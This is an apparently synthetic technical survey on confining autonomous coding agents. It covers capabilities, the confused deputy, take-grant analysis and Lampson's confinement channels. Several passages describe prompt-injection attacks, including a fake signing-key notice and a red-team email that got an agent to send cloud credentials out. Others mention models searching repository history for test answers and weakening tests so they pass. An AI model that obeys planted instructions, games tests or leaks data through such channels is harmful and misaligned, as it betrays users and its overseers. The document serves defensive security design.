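# Least-authority execution environments for autonomous coding and research agents

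## What authority a coding agent has and how much it needs

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands, edits code and acts on the results with little supervision. Research agents do the same with experiments and data. These agents usually run on a developer's computer or a company's server, where they can reach far more than their tasks require. Least authority means giving a program only the authority it needs for its current task. An execution environment is the set of files, processes, network connections and rules within which a program runs. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind both ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, for shared machines on which one user's program could damage another's data.

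### The agent loop

The word "agent" covers several parts that a security analysis has to keep separate. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools, keeps its memory and runs its loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), for example, describes a harness that supplies the loop and execution logic for all of the company's Codex coding products. Tools are the operations the harness offers the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command. A sandbox, where there is one, enforces a boundary on the files, processes and network that a running program can reach.

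*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) defines the agent loop formally. The model reads the context, which is the transcript so far, and emits a proposal (*t*, **a**), where *t* is a tool name and **a** is its concrete arguments. The harness executes the proposal and appends the resulting observation *o*, such as a command's output, to the context. These steps repeat until the model produces a final answer instead of a proposal.

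Only the harness turns the model's text into effects, so it is a natural place to put a check, but a check there is not sufficient. Once the harness has started a shell command, that command's processes read files and open connections directly, and the harness receives only the output. Bouras and colleagues sort tools by effect into reading, writing and executing. Executing is by far the broadest, because an unrestricted shell command can also read and write files, reach the network and install software.

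### What one repair needs

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix one failing test in a repository (a project's code and its version history). The agent keeps a notes file between sessions and is allowed to edit the small tool it uses to run tests. The model proposes the test command. The harness runs it and returns an error message that points to a date-parsing function. The model asks for the source file, proposes an edit, and proposes the test command again. The test passes, and the model writes a closing message to the developer.

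Very little of the machine came into this. If the agent runs under the developer's user account, though, the operating system lets it do whatever the developer can do. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) divides an agent's authority into six dimensions, which give a rough comparison for the failing test:

| Kind of authority | What the repair needs | What the agent inherits from the developer's account |
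|---|---|---|
| Changing files | One source file, perhaps the test, and the notes | Every file the developer can change, other repositories included |
| Running code | One test command | Any program on the machine |
| Reaching outside | Nothing | The internet and the company's internal network |
| Reading secrets | Nothing | Keys, tokens and cloud credentials in the home directory |
| Breadth of effect | One repository | The home directory and every service that accepts the developer's credentials |
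| Lasting effects | The edit and the notes | Startup scripts, scheduled jobs, the agent's own settings |

The same work scores each action from 0 to 1 on every dimension. For each dimension, it takes the highest score in the run and counts only the part above what reviewers judged sufficient for the task. Commands that the sandbox blocks still count, because the model tried to use authority it didn't need.

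The middle column of the table changes with the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub. Summarising one repository's open issues requires two read-only tools. The user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the request after that may concern another repository. A fixed grant that covers all of these requests gives the assistant more access than any one of them needs. It is also not possible to sort actions into safe and unsafe in advance. In an example from *SkillScope* (2026), sending a report to a configured address is appropriate when the user asked for a synchronised report but excessive when the user wanted a local summary.

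A task may have no single smallest grant. The date test might pass after an edit to the parser, which needs write access to a source file, or after an upgrade to a library, which needs the network. Neither grant contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. It found competing minimal grants for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of Google's. Ranking the grants by severity often fails to break the tie. Microsoft's scale gives the same rating to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (separately callable operations) and one that reaches 11. So someone has to choose the "least" grant partly by deciding which operations they would rather permit.

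Letting the model choose how much privilege to use works poorly. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which eleven models commonly picked a more powerful tool than the task required, and did so more often after a failure. Instructing them to prefer the least privilege helped only a little after repeated failures. In the newer experiments, labelling each tool with its privilege and adding an instruction worked consistently better, but the paper still treats both as additions to enforcement outside the model.

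### Permission, authority and ambient authority

Most of the table's entries are things the agent can do directly. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) calls these permissions. It distinguishes them from authority, which includes every effect a program can cause, either directly or through other programs that act on what it sends or writes. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he never has permission, and neither has broken a rule of the system.

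For coding agents, the gap between permission and authority is wide because they write files that other programs run. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent write files in the repository but not run commands or use the network. The agent edits a test file, and the company's build server later fetches the repository and runs the tests. The server has a network connection and the key for publishing releases. The agent only had permission to write a file, but its authority included whatever code in that file could do on the build server. The same problem can arise within the agent's own loop. Bouras and colleagues point out that pytest, a common Python test runner, imports the project's own modules, so an agent that may edit the project and run only pytest can run any code it writes. The agent's editable test-running tool raises the same problem, and a worse one if the harness runs that tool outside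 the sandbox.

How much authority a set of permissions gives depends on how the programs involved behave. Miller and Shapiro describe two bounds on that authority. The cautious bound is based only on which parts of the system can reach which others, and assumes that every program will do anything it is permitted to do. The tighter bound also takes into account the known behaviour of some programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later put such bounds into a formal calculus. For an agent, it is probably sensible to apply the cautious bound to the model, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail, and the tighter bound only to ordinary programs whose code somebody has read. For example, a build server that never runs code from unreviewed branches gives the agent less authority than one that runs code from every branch.

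Most of what an agent inherits is ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. Their example is opening a file in Unix. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the effect with the Unix commands `cp` and `cat`. The command `cp` receives two file names as text and copies one file to the other. Since the user might type any names, `cp` has to run with power over every file the user can read or write. If the user's shell instead opens both files and passes them to `cat`, then `cat` needs only those two open files. An open file passed to a program is close to a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits specified operations on it.

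### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is especially harmful when a program acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so engineers gave it permission to write any file there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

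Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse all names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse all names in SYSX, because someone with proper access to that directory might want output in it. Checking only for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and the user who started it, with no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Eventually, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen logical operators.

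Bouras and colleagues describe the harness of a coding agent as a deputy of this kind, because it holds the user's privileges while the model picks the names it uses them on. The deputy is confused by prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In a repository, such text can arrive through documentation, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, reusable prompt files known as skills, source code comments or command output. In their opening example, a doctored test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the build needs a new value, which is really the attacker's, in a certain source file. A list of forbidden names does not help, for much the same reason as in Hardy's story, since the target is an ordinary source file of the sort the agent is there to edit.

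The group planted injections on each of these five routes in five Python repair tasks. In the comparison set-ups, which relied on ambient authority or on one policy for all the agents in the workflow, the injected action took effect in 33 to 47 of 75 runs.

Unlike Hardy's compiler, a model may have no reliable way to tell whose purpose an action serves. The compiler's code distinguished writes for statistics from writes for the user, and lacked only a way to specify which authority each write should use. A model receives the user's request and the attacker's notice in one stretch of text. Letting the program specify the authority for each action would have been enough at Tymshare, but it is not enough for an agent. Something outside the model has to set the agent's authority before the model reads the untrusted text.

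### Where harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) traces the risks of the company's own agents to three sources. A user may direct the agent to do harm, maliciously or carelessly, for instance by having it run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Finally, an outsider may attack, by prompt injection or by conventional means. Anthropic thinks better models do not clearly reduce the risk from the model itself, because they make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected routes to a goal. Agents also take harmless actions that nobody requested. One of the 39 papers surveyed in Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) measured such actions at rates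 of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting.

At the level of the operating system, a request to read a credentials file is the same whether it began with a careless developer, an overeager model or a poisoned comment. Defences that work on the model have to judge what prompted the request, while a limit on authority applies without that judgement. In a test in February 2026, a researcher on Anthropic's internal attack team persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine-looking steps, the prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's defences take the user's wishes as their reference point, so they had nothing odd to detect when the user supplied the instruction. A file boundary around the credentials, or a block on the outgoing connection,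 would have stopped the transfer anyway. Rashidi argues more generally that even a perfectly well-meaning model can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents that, and that a successful injection achieves nothing if the execution layer blocks the action.

Asking a person to approve each step is the other familiar safeguard. Anthropic's usage data show that users approve about 93% of these prompts and give each one less attention as the number grows. This does not prove that the approvals were wrong, since most requests are presumably fine, but a prompt that users nearly always approve is a weak justification for giving an agent access to the developer's whole account.

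Limiting an agent's authority doesn't prevent mistakes or misuse within the limit. The agent with the failing test must be able to edit source code, so it can also make bad edits or weaken the test until it passes, and code review has to catch those changes.

### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard statement of the underlying rules. Its principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs that somebody must audit when a privilege is misused. Miller and Shapiro note that the principle doesn't specify whether "privilege" means permission or authority. In the build server example, a single write permission would satisfy the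 principle if privilege means permission, but not if it means authority.

Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Claude Code once violated this principle at start-up by reading a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hostile repository could run its own code without consent. Anthropic fixed this by not reading project settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

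Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, had already described the component that would do the checking. A reference monitor compares each reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three conditions for building one:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the checked program can alter is worth nothing.
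- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, or nobody can know that it works.

Anderson's panel compared a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, with this list. Its memory check was switched off whenever the supervisor program ran, and the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A harness that runs the agent's edited test tool without a sandbox repeats the first fault, because it exempts a program that the agent wrote from the checks.

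The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a system's security claims to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as the totality of an operating system's access control mechanisms. *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, adds that designers must build the base so that nothing outside it needs to be trusted. It also warns that confidence in the base falls as it contains more code. A coding agent's model belongs outside the base, as does every file the agent can write.

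Agent sandboxes mostly rely on three mechanisms. A system-call filter, such as seccomp on Linux, makes the operating system's kernel refuse certain requests from a process. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but they still share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel, so its isolation depends mainly on the hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware between the two systems. Anthropic uses all three in its products, along with gVisor, which handles many of a container's system calls before they reach the host's kernel. The company reports that seccomp, gVisor and the hypervisor have been dependable, and that the component that failed was a network proxy its own engineers had written.

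## How capability systems grant, narrow and withdraw authority

### Capability lists

Setting an agent's authority before it reads anything untrusted requires a way to give a program certain resources and no others. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) describes one for shared computers. Every computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of stored data, and gives the computation permission to read, write or execute it, or some combination of these. A process uses a capability by giving its position in the list. If the position is empty, or the process tries to write through a read-only entry, the system suspends the process and notifies the computation that set it up.

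Dennis and Van Horn had debugging in mind. A program under test is probably faulty, so the programmer wants to keep it away from permanent files. The debugger creates a new computation with its own capability list and uses an instruction called `grant` to copy selected capabilities into that list. The copy can permit less than the original. For example, a debugger that may read and execute a segment can pass on execution alone. It can't pass on anything that its own capabilities don't already imply. Another instruction, `ungrant`, deletes an entry from the new computation's list. Repairing the failing test needs much the same arrangement, with the agent in place of the faulty program.

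List positions also suit a language model, which can only produce text. The harness can keep the list and let the model write "read entry 3". The number gives no access outside the list, so the model can safely copy it into its notes or a web request. Some systems instead represent a capability as a secret number that gives access to anyone who knows it. Miller and colleagues call these password capabilities and give the Amoeba operating system as an example. An ordinary access token for a web service works similarly. A model that has seen a token can be tricked into printing it, which is a good reason to keep tokens out of the model's context.

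### The same matrix, stored two ways

An access matrix shows who may do what at one moment. For the failing test it might look like this:

| | Date parser's source file | Notes file | Cloud credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write | read, write | read |
| Agent | read, write | read, write | none |
| Test tool | read | none | none |

A system based on access control lists stores each column of the access matrix with its resource, so the parser's file has a list of everyone who may use it. A capability system gives each row to the program it describes. Miller and colleagues use the term "Equivalence Myth" for the view, often found in textbooks, that the two are equivalent because they hold the same entries. They object that the matrix shows permissions at only one moment, and that the two kinds of system differ in how programs name resources and how the entries change.

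An access list records who may use a resource, but a program has to name the resource separately, usually by its file path. The program can therefore name resources it has no right to use or, like Hardy's compiler, use its own permissions on a resource that someone else named. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a reference to the file for debugging output, and could not have given it a reference to the billing file without already having access to that file.

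Access lists also have to name their users, which is hard when programs constantly start and stop, so in practice they name user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. If the developer, the coding agent and the test tool all run under one account, the top row of the table above applies to all three, and the agent gets the credentials.

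Access lists and capabilities also differ in who controls access. The owner of a resource normally edits its access list, whereas the holder of a capability can pass it on. An access list is therefore convenient for an administrator who wants to change who may use one file, while a capability is convenient for a program that needs to start a helper with access to two files and nothing else.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

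Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives the rules for what is now called the object-capability model. An object here is a combination of code and private state, which can be as small as a single file handle or as large as a running program. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold, and a message may carry further references. An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

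- **Initial conditions.** The reference already exists when the analysis begins. The program that launches the agent starts out with access to the repository.
- **Creation.** An object that creates another holds the only reference to it at first. If the agent creates a scratch file, nobody else can reach that file until the agent shares it.
- **Endowment.** A creator can give a new object references that the creator already holds. The launcher starts the agent with the parser's file and the notes.
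- **Introduction.** An object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other.

Introduction requires the introducer to have access to both parties. For example, an agent that holds the credentials but has no reference to a web server cannot give that server the credentials.

These rules hold only if programs can't get around them. The language or operating system must stop a program from inventing a pointer, reading another object's private state, or communicating through shared global variables. C++ doesn't meet these requirements because a program can turn an integer into a pointer. Neither does Java, unless programmers restrict it, because its static variables let objects interact without holding references to each other.

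Where the rules hold, a reviewer can draw each reference as an arrow and reason from the diagram. Two groups of objects with no connection between them can never become connected, because no object can introduce them. If only one object links the groups, everything that passes between them depends on that object. This reasoning gives the cautious bound on authority from the previous section. Miller points out that the bound can reliably show that an object lacks some authority, but otherwise shows only that the object might have it.

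However, the picture must be complete, including any file that one program writes and another reads. Such a file connects the two programs, as the test file connected the agent to the build server's release key.

### Attenuation with a wrapper

Suppose the agent may read and write the parser's file and wants a helper only to read it. A capability system does not need a special read-only setting for this. The agent can create a small wrapper object that keeps the file reference in its private state and responds only to read requests:

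1. The agent gives the helper a reference to the wrapper and keeps the file reference itself.
2. The helper sends the wrapper a read request, which the wrapper passes to the file before returning the text.
3. If the helper sends a write request, it fails, because the wrapper has no code for writing.
4. The helper can't extract the file reference, because the wrapper's state is private.

The same method works for much finer limits. A wrapper can allow only appending to a file, or running a single test command with fixed arguments. Any program can create a wrapper without operating system privileges, and a mistake in the wrapper can expose only what the wrapper holds.

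A wrapper must also restrict access through the objects it returns. If a read-only wrapper around a directory opens a file by returning the ordinary file object, the helper regains the write access that the wrapper was meant to withhold. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which puts a new wrapper around every reference that passes through it in either direction. Plain data, such as the text of a file, passes through unwrapped.

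### Revocation with a forwarder

A capability by itself gives full and permanent access to the object it names. To be able to withdraw access later, the giver has to put something in between. Miller describes a slightly simplified form of a method that David Redell published in 1974, the caretaker:

1. The agent creates a forwarder, a switch and a variable that both of them use. The variable starts as "enabled".
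2. It gives the forwarder to the helper and keeps the switch.
3. For each request, the forwarder checks the variable and, if it is still enabled, passes the request to the file.
4. When the helper's job is over, the agent uses the switch to set the variable to "disabled".
5. Further requests fail. The helper still holds the forwarder, but it no longer leads anywhere.

If the helper has passed the forwarder to another program, that program loses access too, because it never had a direct reference to the file. The caretaker works only if the target doesn't hand out direct references to itself. If the giver can't rely on that, a membrane can wrap those references too and revoke them all at once.

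Revocation cannot take back information already obtained. A helper that has read a cloud key still has it after the agent cuts the forwarder, so someone has to replace the key. Short-lived access is still useful. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents with a monitor that withdraws access to a file once the subtask that needs it ends. The monitor rejected all ten later attempts to reuse the access, while a comparison system with the same grants but no revocation permitted all ten.

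### From the developer to the agent to a sub-agent

To repair the failing test, the developer starts a launcher that has access to the repository and can run programs. The launcher creates the agent with four references: a read-only wrapper for the repository, read and write access to the parser's file, read and write access to the notes, and an object that runs the one test command. Each reference goes through a forwarder that the launcher can disable. The agent receives no reference to the network or the home directory.

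The agent now needs a list of every place the project uses the date parser. It creates a sub-agent, which is a second model session with its own context, and gives it a forwarder to the read-only wrapper and a channel for its reply. The sub-agent searches the code, sends back a list of files, and loses its access when the agent cuts the forwarder. If the developer instead cancels the whole task, the launcher cuts its own forwarders, which also ends the sub-agent's access because it ran through one of them. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar limit into a programming language, where code written by an agent or sub-agent can use only the names in scope where the program called it.

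The sub-agent has permission only to read, but its authority is wider because the agent reads its reply and may act on it. A poisoned comment in the repository might lead the sub-agent to recommend a harmful edit to the parser, which the agent could then make. A cautious upper bound on the sub-agent's authority therefore includes changing anything the agent can change. The sub-agent still can't reach the credentials, because nothing on the path holds a reference to them.

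The editable test tool needs similar treatment because the agent writes the tool's code and can therefore use any reference the launcher gives the tool. If the launcher gave the tool a network connection for downloading test data, the agent could edit the tool to send data out. A wrapper on the agent's own references would not prevent this, so a reviewer should draw the agent and the tool as a single object.

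### Whether a right can ever reach a program

The repair involves so few references that a reviewer can check them by eye. In a larger system, the reviewer may want an algorithm that decides whether any sequence of future grants could give a particular program a particular right. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defined this question formally.

A configuration in their model is a triple (*S*, *O*, *P*). *S* is the set of subjects (users and programs), and *O* is the set of objects, which includes the subjects. *P* is the access matrix, so *P*[*s*, *o*] is the set of rights that subject *s* has to object *o*. A system's rules are a finite set of commands. Each command may first test whether certain rights are present, and then performs a fixed series of operations from a list of six: enter a right, delete a right, create a subject, create an object, destroy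 a subject, and destroy an object. For example, a command might enter "read" into *P*[*s*′, *f*] if *s* owns file *f*.

A command leaks a right *r* if it adds *r* to a matrix cell that did not contain it. A starting configuration is safe for *r* if no sequence of commands leaks *r*. Almost any useful system leaks by this definition, since owners are supposed to be able to share their files. The paper therefore recommends first deleting from the matrix the subjects trusted not to give the right away.

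Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. The proof turns any Turing machine into a set of access rules:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which holds a right to itself that stands for the symbol in the cell.
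2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
3. One subject also holds a right that stands for the machine's current state, and this marks the position of the machine's reading head.
4. Each possible step of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the head moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

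The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that decides safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method for deciding safety in all systems. No method works for some particular sets of rules, but other sets are quite tractable. Miller notes that readers often misread the theorem as saying that nobody can ever decide safety. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation. They also claimed that this restricted problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast general solution is unlikely. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that part of this argument wrongly ignored the effect of deleting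 rights, and supplied a corrected proof. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, but probably still very slow to compute.

### The take-grant model

A designer can therefore choose rules simple enough to analyse. The best-known example is the take-grant model, for which Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a linear-time algorithm in 1977. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets it out as a graph. The vertices are subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't. An arrow from one vertex to another carries a set of rights, which may include *t* (take) and *g* (grant). Only four rules change the graph:

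- **Take.** If subject *x* has *t* over *y*, and *y* has a right α over *z*, then *x* may acquire α over *z*.
- **Grant.** If subject *x* has *g* over *y* and α over *z*, then *x* may give *y* the right α over *z*.
- **Create.** A subject may create a new vertex and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject may give up rights it has over another vertex.

The statement can•share(α, *x*, *y*, *G*₀) means that, starting from graph *G*₀, some sequence of these rules gives *x* the right α over *y*. It is true if *x* already has that right in *G*₀. Otherwise it is true exactly when all four of these conditions hold:

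1. Some vertex *s* has α over *y* in *G*₀.
2. There is a subject *x*′ such that *x*′ = *x* or *x*′ initially spans to *x*.
3. There is a subject *s*′ such that *s*′ = *s* or *s*′ terminally spans to *s*.
4. There are islands *I*₁, …, *I*ₙ with *x*′ ∈ *I*₁ and *s*′ ∈ *I*ₙ, and a bridge joins *I*ⱼ to *I*ⱼ₊₁ for every 1 ≤ *j* < *n*.

For *x* to acquire the right, some entity must already hold it, some subject must be able to retrieve it from that entity, some subject must be able to pass it to *x*, and a chain of cooperating subjects must connect those two subjects.

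An island is a maximal group of subjects connected by take or grant arrows. Spans and bridges are paths defined by their sequence of arrows. In the notation for these paths, `t` and `g` stand for take and grant, `→` and `←` show whether an arrow points forward or back along the path, and `*` means any number of repetitions. An initial span, `t→* g→`, lets the subject at its start take rights along the path and then grant a right to the vertex at the end. A terminal span, `t→*`, lets the subject at its start take a right from the vertex at the end. A bridge joins two subjects by a path of the form `t→*`, `t←*`, `t→* g→ t←*` or `t→* g← t←*`.

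The direction of arrows inside an island doesn't matter if the subjects cooperate. Suppose the agent has take rights over a sub-agent but no grant rights. The agent can still pass the sub-agent its right to the parser's file. The sub-agent first creates a mailbox over which it has both take and grant rights. The agent takes the grant right over the mailbox from the sub-agent and uses it to put its own right to the file in the mailbox. The sub-agent then takes that right out.

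Bishop shows that checking the condition takes time proportional to the size of the starting graph, even though subjects may create any number of new vertices. In the repair example, suppose the launcher has grant rights over the agent, the agent has grant rights over the sub-agent, and the launcher can read the credentials. The launcher, agent and sub-agent are subjects on one island, so can•share(read, sub-agent, credentials, *G*₀) is true. This result isn't much help, because it assumes that the launcher might give the credentials away. If the reviewer trusts the launcher and deletes it from the graph, no remaining vertex has the right to read the credentials, so the first condition fails and can•share is false. The deletion is justified only if the agent can't alter the launcher's code.

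The model also doesn't account for how programs behave. It can't represent a forwarder that reliably passes on reads and nothing else, because it assumes that every subject will make every grant it can. It also tracks only the movement of rights, not of information. If the agent reads a file and repeats the contents, no right has moved, so Bishop uses additional rules to trace such flows.

### Can capabilities be revoked?

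The best-known practical objection to capabilities is that nobody can take them back. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper in which Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell wrote that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues concede that in the model they defend, no one can remove a capability from its holder, but reply that the forwarder makes the capability useless, which is what the giver wanted.

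They trace the disagreement to a misleading comparison between capabilities and door keys. A lock can't hold keys of its own and act for a visitor, so the comparison leaves no way to put a forwarder between the holder and the resource. People can also give copies of keys to anyone they meet, which led some researchers to conclude that capabilities can't confine a program. In the object-capability model, however, resources can be programs, and a reference can be passed only along an existing reference.

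Jerry Leichter, writing on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering such objections with extensions to the capability model. This seems unfair about revocation, since Miller builds the forwarder from operations already in Dennis and Van Horn's design, and Redell had described it by 1974. Still, the owner of an access list can remove a name at any time, while the giver of a capability can revoke it only if they inserted a forwarder beforehand. A harness can reduce this problem by putting a forwarder in front of everything it gives an agent. This should add little delay compared with the time a model takes to produce its next request.

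An administrator auditing a file can read its access list to see which accounts may use it, while capabilities are scattered among their holders. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to reach an object, but Miller observes that the list would omit a program using a forwarder. Unix has the same gap, because a process can relay requests for another that has no access of its own. An access list therefore records permission well but can miss programs that have authority through an intermediary.

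### What current systems make into a capability

The word "capability" has an unrelated meaning in Linux and other Unix-like systems, one that often appears in the settings of agent containers. POSIX capabilities are a fixed set of flags that divide up the administrator's powers. For example, CAP_CHOWN lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. Removing such flags from a container is useful, but they can't be used to limit an agent to one repository because they don't apply to particular files.

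Four systems do use capabilities in the sense of this section, at very different levels:

| System | What a capability refers to | How a program narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a small operating-system kernel | Kernel objects: memory, threads, message channels, interrupt handlers | It makes a copy with fewer rights |
| Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system | Open file descriptors: files, directories, sockets, processes | It removes operations from the descriptor's list of rights |
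| CHERI, an extension to processor designs | A range of memory addresses | It shrinks the range or removes permissions such as writing |
| WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) | Handles to directories, files and other resources that the host supplies | The host supplies a smaller directory or its own version of a function |

seL4 is the closest to Dennis and Van Horn. Programs refer to capabilities by their position in tables that the kernel protects, and sending a capability over a message channel requires a grant right on that channel. The kernel also records which capabilities derive from which, so a single operation can delete every copy made from a given one, with no forwarder. The seL4 proof project includes a take-grant model, though its documentation warns that the model is not connected with the kernel's code. The project's proofs about the code itself are separate work.

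Capsicum builds on Unix file descriptors, which refer to open files and are already close to capabilities, as the `cat` example showed. An ordinary Unix process can also open any path its account permits, but a process in Capsicum's capability mode can open files only relative to a directory descriptor it already holds. A test process with a descriptor for the repository could open the parser's source but could not name the developer's keys. Ordinary programs open their libraries and settings by path, so someone usually has to adapt them before they can run in this mode.

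WASI avoids some of that difficulty because a WebAssembly program never has direct access to the operating system. It can call only the functions its host provides, and it reaches files through directories the host opened for it. The developer must still compile the program and its dependencies for WebAssembly, which is a serious obstacle for a repository that relies on arbitrary native tools.

CHERI works inside a process. CHERI processors attach a hidden tag to each valid pointer and clear the tag if ordinary data overwrites it, so a program can't forge a pointer from an integer. This could stop a faulty date-parsing library written in C from corrupting the rest of the test process, but it would not affect which files that process may open.

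## How a program can be confined

A capability system can control which files a program reads, but a program that has read a file may still pass its contents to someone else. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent this on a shared computer, where a customer gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The service might do its job badly or leak the data to its owner. Lampson concentrated on leaks because they usually leave no evidence, whereas a customer who gets the wrong output can use it as evidence and ask for compensation. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A confined program cannot pass information to anyone except its caller.

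The method has to confine any program, including one written to leak information. It doesn't have to keep every program working, and the system may stop a program that tries to escape.

When an agent repairs the failing test, the developer is the customer, the agent is the service, and the company's source code is the private data. The agent's maker may be honest, but an outsider may plant a prompt injection that makes the agent leak the code. The same rules apply, because confinement stops the agent from sending data to anyone but the developer. It doesn't limit what the agent gives the developer, though. If the agent copies a password into its patch and the developer publishes the patch, the password leaks even though confinement worked.

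### Seven ways to leak

Lampson gave seven examples, numbered from 0, and sorted them into three classes of channel. The last column adds a rough counterpart for a coding agent.

| | How the service passes data on | Channel | Counterpart for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It remembers the data until its owner calls it | Storage | Notes from one session that another session reads |
| 1 | It writes a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | A file in a shared folder |
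| 2 | It creates a temporary file and gives its owner access | Storage | A file in a temporary directory that other users can read |
| 3 | It sends a message to its owner's process | Storage | A network request |
| 4 | It encodes data in the bill for its work | Legitimate | The usage that a model provider records for billing |
| 5 | It opens and closes files, and another program detects the locks | Storage | Locks on a shared package cache |
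| 6 | It varies how much it computes and how much it uses the disk | Covert | Changes in load on a shared build machine |

A storage channel is anything the operating system's supervisor (now usually called the kernel) maintains that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels carry information out as part of the service's normal work. Covert channels were never meant to carry information.

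Example 5 is less obvious than the other storage channels. Some systems don't let one program write a file while another is reading it. A service with read access can therefore signal one bit by holding the file open or closing it, and three such files are enough to send a steady stream of bits. Lampson's remedy was to let the service continue with a private copy whenever another program wants to write, so that the writer can't tell whether the service had the file open. The classification is open to dispute. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, a review of the forty years after Lampson's work, report that Kemmerer later counted file locks as covert channels rather than storage channels because they are not data objects.

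### Lampson's rules applied to an agent

Consider first an agent that doesn't modify itself: it keeps no notes, and its test tool is fixed.

A confined program must be **memoryless**, meaning that it keeps no information from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect one user's data and hand it over when its owner next calls it. A harness can meet this rule by starting every session in a fresh sandbox and deleting the sandbox once the developer has the patch. Storage Capsules, a research system described by Crowell and colleagues, does something similar with a whole virtual machine. It saves the machine's state and cuts off the network before the user opens sensitive files, then restores the saved state before reconnecting. An agent that keeps notes breaks the rule if a later session with network access can read what an earlier session wrote about a secret.

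A memoryless program can't leak if it also makes no calls on any other program. Lampson considered this rule, total isolation, sufficient but impractical. A "call" here includes every transfer of control the program causes, even when it asks the supervisor to read a file or waits for the disk. Under total isolation, the agent could not open the date parser, start the tests or send a prompt to a model on another machine.

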